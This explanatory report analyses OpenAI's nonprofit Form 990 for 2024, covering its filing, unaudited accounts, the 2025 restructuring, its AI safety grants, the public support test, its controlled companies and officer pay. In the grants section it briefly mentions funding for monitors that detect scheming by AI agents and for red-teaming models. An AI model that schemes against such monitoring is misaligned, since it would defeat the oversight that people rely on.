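# OpenAI's nonprofit tax return for 2024 (Form 990)

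## What the return is and when it was filed

A nonprofit corporation controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Like most US tax-exempt organizations, the nonprofit must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and anyone may read it. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 makes the nonprofit look like a small charity, with $14.7 million in assets, $7.6 million in grants over the year (mostly for AI safety research) and one employee. The return also lists thirteen companies that the nonprofit controls, but gives no value for any of them. Investors had valued the business that those companies run at $157 billion, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

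Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return on 17 November 2025. It is called the 2024 return because returns are named for the year they cover. OpenAI had reorganized on 28 October, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California finished a long review of its plans. The nonprofit changed its name that day from OpenAI, Inc. to OpenAI Foundation, but it remains the same legal entity with the same taxpayer number.

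### Form 990

Form 990 is an information return. A charity files it to show how it uses its tax exemption, rather than to calculate what it owes, as a business would. Section 6033 of the tax code requires the information, and section 6104 makes the completed form available for public inspection, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990*. The public has a stake in how a charity uses its exemption because the charity usually pays no income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts.

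Which version of the form an organization files depends on its size. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, in its Nonprofit Explorer database, an organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ, and one with revenue under $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard. Private foundations file a separate form, the 990-PF. OpenAI's nonprofit had $691,271 in revenue in 2024 and $14.7 million in assets, well over both limits for the 990-EZ.

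The full form has a twelve-part core covering topics including the filer's mission, board, pay, income, spending and balance sheet. One part is a checklist, and the filer must attach a lettered schedule with details for each "Yes" answer. In the 2024 return, Schedule A supports the nonprofit's claim to be a public charity (a charity with broad support, exempt from some rules for private foundations). Schedule I lists the grants, Schedule J gives more detail on pay, and Schedule R lists related organizations, which control the filer, are controlled by it or share a parent with it. Schedule O provides space for explanations.

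Schedule B of Form 990 lists a nonprofit's contributors, and most filers can withhold their names and addresses from the public. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024 and answered that it did not have to complete the schedule.

The nonprofit says it must also file a copy of the return with California and Delaware, the two states whose attorneys general reviewed the restructuring.

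### What stands behind the figures

The IRS does not vouch for what a charity writes on the form, though it does reject returns that are incomplete or the wrong type for the organization, as the IRS (2025) warned filers in an April notice. The main safeguard for the contents is the signature. Altman declared under penalties of perjury that he had examined the return and that to the best of his knowledge it was "true, correct, and complete". This declaration puts a signer at risk of those penalties if he lies, but not if he believes a wrong figure.

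Fontanello Duffield & Otake, a San Francisco accounting firm, prepared the return, though a preparer is responsible only for information that the preparer knows about. OpenAI says in Schedule O that the nonprofit's audit committee of independent directors reviews and approves each Form 990, and that every board member then receives a copy before filing. The board had nine voting members at the end of 2024, and the nonprofit counts eight of them as independent.

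OpenAI reported on the return that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed its financial statements but that none had audited them. An accountant who compiles statements puts management's figures in the proper form and offers no assurance about them. In a review, the accountant also questions management and looks for numbers that seem out of line, which gives limited assurance. Only an auditor tests the records against outside evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. The form covers compilation and review in a single question, so OpenAI's answer doesn't show which one took place.

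The nonprofit gave the opposite answers a year earlier. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, it reported that an independent accountant had audited its financial statements as part of a consolidated set that covered more than the nonprofit. The form does not require filers to explain such a change, and OpenAI did not explain it in Schedule O.

The lack of an audit weakens some of the 2024 figures more than others. About 96 percent of the nonprofit's reported assets were cash, which is hard to misstate by accident, and outsiders can check a grant with the university or charity that received it. The lack of an audit matters more to readers who want to learn about the wider group, because a consolidated audit would have covered more than the nonprofit's cash. Readers also cannot consult the financial statements behind the return. The nonprofit wrote "No documents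 available to the public except as required by law" when asked how it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available.

The descriptive passages deserve more caution than the numbers because a filer describes its accomplishments in its own words, and nobody outside has to approve them. OpenAI's nonprofit used those passages partly to list what its companies did in 2024, including early work on the video model Sora and the free release of the reasoning model o1-mini.

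### OpenAI's structure in 2024

OpenAI started as a research lab in December 2015, according to its court filing against Elon Musk, one of its early backers (OpenAI, 2025). It was then only a nonprofit. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations or take part in developing commercial products, ABC News reported from the application. Four years after its founding, it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors and pay for computing power, according to CalMatters (2025), a California news site. By 2024 the nonprofit controlled a group of companies through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. Under this capped-profit structure, investors and employees could profit only up to a limit, and anything the companies distributed above that limit would go to the nonprofit. A charity must report such a change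 of course on its annual returns, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done so.

### The review, the restructuring and the signature

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Two state attorneys general had a say in the plan. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state.

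Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of OpenAI's recapitalization on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) made the review public at the end of that month and quotes her letter to OpenAI's lawyers. She wanted to see the terms of any deal before it closed.

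It is harder to date the start of California's investigation. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), released on 28 October 2025, Rob Bonta spoke of an investigation "over the last year and a half". Taken literally, that reaches back to about April 2024, some five months before Reuters reported any plan to restructure. Bonta may have been rounding up. He may also have been counting earlier inquiries, since the consumer group Public Citizen had been urging both attorneys general to investigate OpenAI after its board fired Altman in late 2023. The firmest early date is 6 December 2024, when a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI asking for its restructuring plan and the value of its assets. The letter, which CalMatters obtained, was part of what the office called an ongoing investigation,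 so California was certainly investigating by then. Bloomberg had reported talks between the office and OpenAI in November.

Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024, five weeks after Jennings had begun. The nonprofit was still OpenAI, Inc.

In 2025, under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control and instead proposed a public benefit corporation beneath it. Both offices then reviewed the new plan. OpenAI notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the nonprofit's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is dated 27 October. On 28 October, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta announced his decision. Fortune (2025) reported that day that the for-profit arm had become OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. OpenAI, Inc. became OpenAI Foundation.

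The 2024 return was signed on 17 November, and the attorneys general had already decided by the time OpenAI filed it.

The return was signed on Monday 17 November 2025, the last day it could be filed on time with an extension. A charity whose year ends in December must file by 15 May, but it can get an automatic six-month extension by filing Form 8868, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. That moves the deadline to 15 November, which was a Saturday in 2025. When a deadline, including an extended one, falls on a weekend, a return is on time if the IRS receives it by the next business day, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* for tax year 2024. A signature date is not a filing date, but a return signed on 17 November had to be filed that day to avoid the daily penalty for lateness.

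There is no good reason to think OpenAI delayed its 2024 return on purpose, because it files near the end of its extension whether or not a review is closing. Altman signed the return due in 2024 on Wednesday 13 November, two days before the extended deadline.

Even so, the public had only older returns to read during Jennings's review. When she opened it, the newest annual return available to the public was for 2022. From mid-November 2024 until the review ended, the newest was for 2023. On the day the two attorneys general announced their decisions, the latest public balance sheet was almost 22 months old.

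The attorneys general did not depend on public returns. Lamerdin wrote to ask for asset values directly. Jennings hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. The California Attorney General based the October agreement on documents and information that OpenAI and its advisers had supplied, and made it conditional on their accuracy. Neither office has published a list of those documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included the 2024 accounts, though they may well have. Critics who petitioned Bonta had the 2023 return to work from. In a letter of 15 May 2025 answering their petition, OpenAI (2025) could refer to matters it had "discussed in detail with your office".

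### An old structure under a new name

Because the return was signed late, it includes a change of name from October 2025. A filer must report changes to its governing documents since it filed its previous return, including those made after the tax year ended. OpenAI recorded the new name in Schedule O and put "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc" at the head of the form ("fka" means "formerly known as"). Both the figures and the description of the group stop at 31 December 2024. In Schedule R the nonprofit wrote that "OpenAI Foundation's for-profit subsidiaries have a capped profit structure", although the restructuring had already replaced the caps with ordinary shares.

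OpenAI seems to have put the new name into parts of the previous year's text by search and replace. In the 2023 return, OpenAI called the nonprofit the governing body "for all of OpenAI". In the 2024 return this became "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean the nonprofit governs itself. An education program called OpenAI Scholars also became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars". These errors don't affect the numbers, but anyone who reads the 2024 return as a description of today's OpenAI Foundation will get the structure wrong. The 2025 return is the first that can cover the new structure.

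### Where to read it

ProPublica gives figures extracted from every return from 2016 to 2024, so it is the quickest place to compare years. The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, hosts full copies of the 2023 and 2024 returns, including the schedules. OpenAI does not post the form on its own website, according to Charity Navigator's ratings page *Openai Inc*, which gives the nonprofit a zero on that point. ProPublica and Charity Navigator both still list the nonprofit under its old name, so the surest way to find it in a database is by its taxpayer number, 81-0861541.

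The nonprofit filed the ordinary Form 990, which private foundations may not use, and it claims the status of a public charity. Some databases may mislabel the return as a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, an easy mistake because the nonprofit's new name includes the word "Foundation". In US tax law, whether a charity is a private foundation depends mainly on where its money comes from, not on its name. A private foundation must pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and can own only a limited part of any business. The ownership limit would be hard to reconcile with control of OpenAI.

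## The money and the grants

OpenAI's nonprofit reported expenses of $7,775,308 for 2024, more than eleven times its revenue of $691,271. It covered the $7,084,037 deficit from savings.

### Income, spending and reserves

Investment income made up $686,838 of the 2024 revenue, or 99.4 percent, and gifts made up the other $4,433. Gifts were down from $5,023,159 in 2023, and total revenue fell by 87 percent.

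The investment income looks like bank interest. It equals about 3.9 percent of the average of the opening and closing cash balances, and the balance sheet lists no stocks or bonds that could have earned it. But the nonprofit entered all its cash on the line for cash that earns no interest. It probably used the wrong line, which would not change the totals.

Grants took 97.9 percent of the spending. The other $164,975 ran the organization:

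- $75,163 for accounting
- $47,000 for depreciation
- $15,250 for bank fees
- $14,076 for the pay and payroll tax of its one employee
- $13,486 for equipment and office costs

The nonprofit's overhead was 2 percent, mostly because OpenAI's companies paid nearly all the compensation of its officers and directors. Overhead that low would be remarkable for an independent charity.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
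|---|---:|---:|
| Cash | $20,742,381 | $14,088,973 |
| Buildings and equipment | $93,732 | $0 |
| Intangible assets | $233,142 | $233,142 |
| Other assets | $1,608,998 | $342,921 |
| Total assets | $22,678,253 | $14,665,036 |
| Liabilities | $1,545,913 | $616,733 |
| Net assets | $21,132,340 | $14,048,303 |

Net assets, or total assets minus liabilities, fell by exactly the amount of the deficit. Total assets fell by somewhat more, $8.0 million, because the nonprofit also cut its liabilities by $929,180.

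Most of these reserves came from old gifts. According to ProPublica, the nonprofit received $33.6 million in contributions in 2019, and its net assets rose that year from $2.2 million to $30.8 million. Net assets have fallen every year since except 2023.

At the 2024 rate of loss, the remaining $14.0 million would last just under two years, to about the end of 2026, though this is not a forecast. The balance sheet does not include a value for the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, and the October 2025 restructuring changed that stake.

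### The 22 awards

Schedule I itemizes all $7,610,333 in grants as 22 cash awards to 21 recipients, all in the United States. The University of Michigan received two.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose given in Schedule I |
|---|---:|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Superalignment research |
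| Harvard University | $518,000 | Superalignment research |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Superalignment research |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Superalignment research |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 | Superalignment research |
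| Cornell University | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Michigan | $102,000 | Superalignment research |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| Operation HOPE | $500,000 | Research on AI and economic opportunity |
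| Turnio PBC | $500,000 | Language models for education, health and economics |
| Benefits Data Trust | $100,000 | OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize |
| Digital Green Foundation | $100,000 | AI for small-scale farming |
| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Khanmigo, its AI tutor, for school districts |
| Recidiviz | $50,000 | OpenAI Foundation Day Grant |
| Total | $7,610,333 | |

The fourteen Superalignment grants come to $4,927,000, or 64.7 percent of the total. Including the awards to Meridian Prime and the Center for AI Safety, grants for safety work come to $6,260,333, or 82.3 percent. The other six awards total $1,350,000.

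Turnio, a company in Denver, is the only recipient that the nonprofit did not list as a tax-exempt charity or university. A charity may fund a business if the money serves a charitable purpose, and OpenAI stated that all its grants did. It also wrote that it "may" require a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the recipient and the grant, so readers can't tell which of the 22 awards came with conditions.

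### The Superalignment grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for outside researchers studying how to get AI systems more capable than people to do what people intend. OpenAI called its own project on this problem "Superalignment." The grants were announced in December 2023, so most of the money would have gone out in 2024.

OpenAI's argument for the program started from its main training method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued that if a superhuman model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

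The program favored three lines of research. Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, as a human would be. Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings, perhaps well enough to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. All fourteen awards in the 2024 return fall within the advertised range, and each is under $1 million. The awards to Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania equal the fellowship amount, so they may have been fellowships paid through the universities.

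OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. It had probably decided on the grants by then. *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), a post by one of the people who set up the program, gives 18 February as the application deadline, and OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks. The return gives no payment dates, so it doesn't show how much of the money was paid after the team closed.

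The $4,927,000 in the return is 49 percent of the announced $10 million. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, may account for part of the difference. OpenAI launched the program "in partnership with" him, and Aschenbrenner thanked him for his support, but neither said how much he contributed. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, but gave no source. If Schmidt Futures paid half directly to researchers, the nonprofit's $4.9 million would be almost exactly the other half.

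OpenAI's companies may also have paid some of the awards, or the nonprofit may have paid more in 2025. The nonprofit reported no grants payable at the end of 2024, which is some evidence against large unpaid commitments, though conditional promises need not appear on that line. It also reported no grants to individuals, although they had been free to apply. OpenAI may also have awarded less than it announced. The $4.9 million is best read as a minimum for what the program paid out, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

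OpenAI later funded outside alignment research in a different way, by adding money to an existing fund. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with other backers. The Alignment Project already had its own selection process, and the grant let it support more of the projects it had vetted.

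### The AI Safety Fund and the Center for AI Safety

The largest single award, $1,000,000, went to Meridian Prime, an organization that passes money on to others. Meridian Prime was the independent administrator of the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, and all four put money into the fund. So did several philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

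The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million, so the nonprofit's award is less than a tenth of the total. The return doesn't show whether OpenAI's companies also contributed. The fund was meant mainly to pay for new ways of evaluating AI models and for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities or weaknesses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

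The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, with an advisory committee of outside experts. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This made the fund somewhat less independent, because the Forum's founding members are the companies whose models the grantees may test. The announcement also named 11 new grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

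The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $333,333 in each of 2023 and 2024. Each payment looks like a third of a $1 million award, though neither return describes it that way.

### New York University and the shift from 2023

OpenAI's 2023 return lists a $395,000 grant to New York University, which it called an "Ethics & Journalism Grant". It was the largest award of that year. The university is not among the 2024 recipients. The grant is sometimes attributed to the 2024 return, an easy mistake because Altman signed the 2023 return in November 2024.

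The New York University grant was typical of the nonprofit's giving in 2023, when its $2,641,712 in grants went largely to ethics, economic research and democratic input into AI. The democratic input grants paid for experiments in choosing the rules for AI systems democratically.

| Purpose | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI safety | $333,333 | $6,260,333 |
| Democratic input | $964,046 | $0 |
| Ethics | $728,333 | $0 |
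| Economic opportunity | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| Other | $366,000 | $750,000 |
| Total | $2,641,712 | $7,610,333 |

This grouping follows the purposes given in the two returns. The ethics money in 2023 went to New York University and Duke University. Duke received $333,333 for research on AI and morality. The figure for democratic input includes $326,046 in foreign grants. Most of these are labeled only "AI Research", but in a note on its foreign grants, OpenAI describes them as part of the democratic experiments.

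Safety's share of the grants rose from 12.6 percent to 82.3 percent, mostly because of the Superalignment program. Without that program's grants, the 2024 total would have been $2,683,333, almost the same as the year before. Grants for anything other than safety fell from $2.3 million to $1.35 million, and the nonprofit made no grants abroad in 2024.

Some organizations received grants in both 2023 and 2024. The grant to Operation HOPE, which works on economic opportunity, doubled to $500,000, and Khan Academy received $100,000 each year. Harvard and Michigan each received a grant for democratic input in 2023 and Superalignment funding in 2024.

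### The public support test

The nonprofit's gifts also determine what kind of charity it is. To count as publicly supported, a charity like this one normally needs at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public or from government. OpenAI reported $7,693,730 in gifts for 2020 to 2024 and $1,175,096 in investment income, for total support of $8,868,826. It counted all the gifts as public support:

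$7,693,730 ÷ $8,868,826 = 86.75 percent

The share was 98.78 percent in the 2023 return. It fell mainly because the five-year window no longer included the $33.6 million in gifts from 2019, so interest made up a larger part of a much smaller total.

When a charity calculates its public support, it must leave out any amount that a single donor gave over the five years beyond 2 percent of total support, which here is $177,377. This 2 percent limit keeps a charity that relies on one rich backer from qualifying as publicly supported. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities are exempt, presumably because their money already comes from many sources.

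OpenAI excluded nothing under this rule. That would be correct if the large gifts came from public charities, or if no donor gave more than $177,377. In the second case, the $5.0 million received in 2023 would have come from at least 29 donors. The public copy of the 2023 return replaces the donor information with the word "RESTRICTED", so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The 2023 gifts would match half of the Superalignment program in size and timing, but no document connects them to Schmidt.

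The donors' identity could matter a good deal. Suppose, hypothetically, that $5 million of the 2023 gifts came from one donor who was subject to the limit, and that every other gift counted in full. OpenAI would then have to exclude $4,822,623:

($7,693,730 − $4,822,623) ÷ $8,868,826 = 32.4 percent

That is just under one third, but the nonprofit still would not have become a private foundation for 2024. Under Schedule A, a charity that falls below one third can qualify on the previous year's percentage, and on the same assumption the 2023 figure would still be about 89 percent, because that window included the 2019 gifts. A charity with at least 10 percent public support can also qualify by explaining on the form how its facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported.

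The share would drop to about 4 percent, too low for the 10 percent test, if the $2,661,461 in gifts that the nonprofit received in 2020 also came from a single donor subject to the limit. The nonprofit could still keep its status for 2024 based on the previous year's percentage, provided the 2019 gifts counted.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke the rule. The nonprofit knows who its donors are, and it seems to have applied the limit before. It reported a public support share of only 53.64 percent for 2022, although ProPublica's figures show $86.2 million in gifts over the five years to 2022 and less than $2 million in other income. A share that low suggests that the nonprofit left roughly $40 million from large donors out of public support. Gifts in that period peaked in 2018, which no longer counted in the 2023 return.

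## Control of the companies and dealings with them

Besides making grants, the nonprofit governed the companies that build and sell OpenAI's products. It listed thirteen of them in Schedule R of the return.

| Company | Directly controlled by | Tax treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | Part of the nonprofit |
| OpenAI Holdings LLC | OpenAI GP LLC | Partnership |
| OpenAI Global LLC | OpenAI GP LLC | Partnership |
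| Aestas LLC | OpenAI GP LLC | Partnership |
| OpenAI LLC | OpenAI GP LLC | Corporation |
| OAI Corporation | OpenAI Holdings LLC | Corporation |
| OpenAI International Inc | OpenAI LLC | Corporation |
| Six foreign companies | OpenAI LLC | Corporation |

The tax treatment matters because a partnership's profits and losses pass to its members, while a corporation pays tax on its own profits. The foreign companies are in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. The 2023 return didn't list them or OpenAI International, though some of the foreign companies may have existed before then. OpenAI gave all thirteen companies the same primary activity, "Research and Technology", so readers can't tell from Schedule R which one sells ChatGPT.

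OpenAI left the income and asset columns blank for every company and omitted the nonprofit's ownership percentage in the twelve companies below OpenAI GP. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) call for all of these figures and allow a reasonable estimate if the filer lacks the partnership's tax statement. The income blanks may mean zero, because OpenAI wrote that the companies allocated the nonprofit no income or loss in 2024. That doesn't explain the missing percentages, which OpenAI also left out in 2023.

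The nonprofit's directors are at the top of the chain of control. They are also its only members, and the members elect the directors, so the board chooses its own successors.

### Two meanings of control

OpenAI described the nonprofit as the group's governing body and wrote that each related organization "is legally bound to pursue the Organizations mission". But it answered "No" to the question of whether the nonprofit had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. Both statements can be correct because the tax rules define control in two ways.

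Schedule R uses the broader definition of control. An organization controls a partnership or LLC if it owns more than half of the profits or capital. According to the IRS, it also has control if it is one of three or fewer managing members, however small its stake. OpenAI answered "Yes" for each of the three partnerships when asked whether the nonprofit was a general or managing partner.

Under section 512(b)(13), control depends only on ownership. A nonprofit controls a corporation if it owns more than 50 percent of the stock, by voting power or value, and a partnership if it owns more than 50 percent of the profits or capital, according to Tax990's *How should organizations record the payment transactions made with a controlled entity*. A charity normally pays no tax on rent or interest, so without this rule it could own a taxable business and take out the profits as rent, which the business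 would deduct. Interest, annuities, royalties and rent from a controlled entity therefore get special tax treatment, as the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains.

A nonprofit that manages a partnership but owns little of it meets the first test and fails the second. This probably explains OpenAI's answers, but two points remain unclear.

One is OpenAI LLC, which the nonprofit reported as a corporation for tax purposes. For a stock corporation, both tests require owning more than half the stock, so they should produce the same result. OpenAI's "No" could still be right if OpenAI LLC counts as an LLC under Schedule R and the nonprofit's power to manage it doesn't count as voting power.

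The other is the nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps. Its share of each additional dollar of profit was small while investors were below their caps, but would have been close to 100 percent once they reached them. OpenAI could have settled the matter by filling in the percentage column, which asks for the nonprofit's share of profits or capital, whichever is greater.

OpenAI gave one example of the board using its control. In May 2024 the nonprofit formed a Safety and Security Committee, now chaired by the director Zico Kolter, to oversee critical safety and security measures. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations in five areas, including independent governance and transparency. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit and its companies adopted the recommendations, but its account doesn't show whether the board ever overruled the companies.

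### The stake in 2024

OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit had "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies, which it received in return for an initial contribution of assets. The balance sheet shows neither this interest nor the right to profits above the caps; all three lines for investments are zero.

The likely reason is that the stake was recorded at book value. An owner usually first records a stake at what it gave up to get it. With a partnership, it may then add its share of the profits and subtract its share of the losses and any payouts. If the nonprofit contributed mostly research, the starting figure was probably low, because accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense rather than an asset. Early losses could have reduced even a larger figure to zero. The right to profits above the caps may never have had a book value, because it depended on profits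 the companies had not yet made.

Form 990's schedule of investments lets a filer value them at cost or at their market value at the end of the year. The zeros are therefore no evidence that OpenAI hid an asset, but they are a poor measure of what the stake was worth.

The value of the nonprofit's claim on profits depended on how high the caps on investors' returns were. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return $1 billion to the investor before the nonprofit received anything from it. The amount the nonprofit received would have ranged from very little if OpenAI were moderately successful to an enormous amount if it were extremely successful.

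### The stake after the restructuring

The New York Times obtained the 2025 return and reported on it on 1 December 2026. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total of $167 billion, up from about $14 million at the start of the year, made it the largest US charity by estimated assets.

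Part of the increase comes from a change in accounting, because the stake previously had no book value and now has an estimated one. But the nonprofit's rights also changed in the restructuring, when it exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, as ordinary equity. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that equity at about $130 billion and wrote that the nonprofit would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The $26.8 billion in rights is probably the value of this right to receive more, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes as warrants, or rights to acquire shares later.

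A simple model shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let C be the most that investors and employees could receive under the caps, and V the total that the companies ever pay out. Leaving aside the small investment interest, the old right paid nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. A 26 percent shareholding pays 0.26V from the first dollar. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

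The old right was better only if total payouts went more than about 35 percent above the caps. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps came to $1 trillion:

| Total payouts | Old right | 26 percent of the shares |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The model leaves out the rights to more shares, which help the nonprofit, and any new shares sold to investors, which would reduce its percentage. It also ignores timing. The nonprofit can sell ordinary shares or borrow against them more easily than it could a claim on distant profits, subject to any limits on sales. Taylor made a similar point when he wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable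 work.)

The 26 percent is a share of the company's equity and doesn't measure control, so it can't by itself support the claim that the nonprofit gave up three quarters of its control. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit had kept control.

The new structure should also make it harder to answer "No" on section 512(b)(13). Because OpenAI Group is a corporation, the test of control is the same for Schedule R and section 512(b)(13). With 26 percent of the value, the nonprofit would need more than half of the voting power to list OpenAI Group as a subsidiary in Schedule R, and OpenAI Group would then also be a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13).

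The nonprofit made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025, over five times the 2024 total. This was 0.02 percent of the year-end value of its stake, though it had held the new shares for two months. 凤凰网 reported that by early December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

### Dealings between the nonprofit and its companies

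The nonprofit reported three kinds of dealings with its companies in 2024. They performed services for it, shared facilities or other assets with it and reimbursed some of its expenses. It reported no dividends or gifts from them.

OpenAI gave no amounts for these dealings, but it probably didn't have to. The IRS requires amounts for dealings with two kinds of related organization: controlled entities under section 512(b)(13), and tax-exempt organizations that are not charities. A filer must report rent, interest, royalties and annuities from a controlled entity whatever the amount, but most other types of dealing only above $50,000 a year. The nonprofit listed no tax-exempt related organizations and answered "No" on section 512(b)(13), so if that answer is correct, it had no amounts to report.

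In the 2023 return, OpenAI also answered "No", but it gave amounts anyway, all for dealings with OpenAI Global:

- $2,426,005 for leasing facilities, equipment or other assets to the company
- $535,966 for expenses that the company reimbursed
- $62,675 for sharing paid employees

The lease is puzzling because the nonprofit was the landlord but reported no rent among its income for 2023, and its total revenue apart from gifts was only $340,089. It also owned little that it could lease, since its buildings and equipment had cost $369,557. It may have held the lease on an office that OpenAI Global used and paid for, without the payments being counted in the nonprofit's income. Filers report the fair market value of what was exchanged, which need not be cash. The nonprofit reported no lease with its companies in 2024.

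The only figure in the 2024 return for money owed within the group is the $44,762 that the nonprofit owed to an unnamed affiliate at the end of the year.

### The joint venture safeguards

A charity that goes into business with investors can lose its tax exemption if the business serves the investors rather than the charity's purposes. The IRS therefore asks on the form whether the filer followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures and took steps to protect its exempt status. OpenAI answered "Yes", but wrote in Schedule O that the nonprofit "does not have a written joint venture policy" with its for-profit subsidiaries.

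The two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have had a written procedure that it didn't regard as a policy, or it may have answered "Yes" because it had taken protective steps. OpenAI gave the same answer and nearly the same explanation in 2023. The tax code does not require such a policy, so OpenAI had little to gain from a wrong answer.

OpenAI listed four safeguards in place of a policy. The nonprofit:

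- kept control of the companies so that they would further its charitable purposes
- required their governing documents to put those purposes ahead of maximizing profits for other participants
- set up a structure in which the companies' activities would not flow through to it
- required any contract with it to be on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unrelated parties would accept, or on better terms for the nonprofit

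These would be substantial protections, but outsiders can't check most of them from the return. The first two depend on the companies' governing documents, which are not attached. The third is hard to see in Schedule R, where the nonprofit manages three partnerships through a company that tax law treats as part of the nonprofit. Outsiders can't check the fourth without amounts or terms for the 2024 dealings.

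### Pay

The nonprofit itself paid $12,933 in salary in 2024, all to Chris Clark, its treasurer and secretary. Related organizations paid him and eleven other current or former officers and directors $1,551,673.

| Person | Role | Pay from related organizations |
|---|---|---:|
| Greg Brockman | Former director | $240,176 |
| Chris Clark | Treasurer and secretary | $166,484 |
| Lawrence Summers | Director | $143,702 |
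| Adam D'Angelo | Director | $140,000 |
| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | Director | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor | Director | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | Director | $127,500 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former director | $108,149 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | $99,030 |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | $65,638 |
| Zico Kolter | Director | $53,494 |

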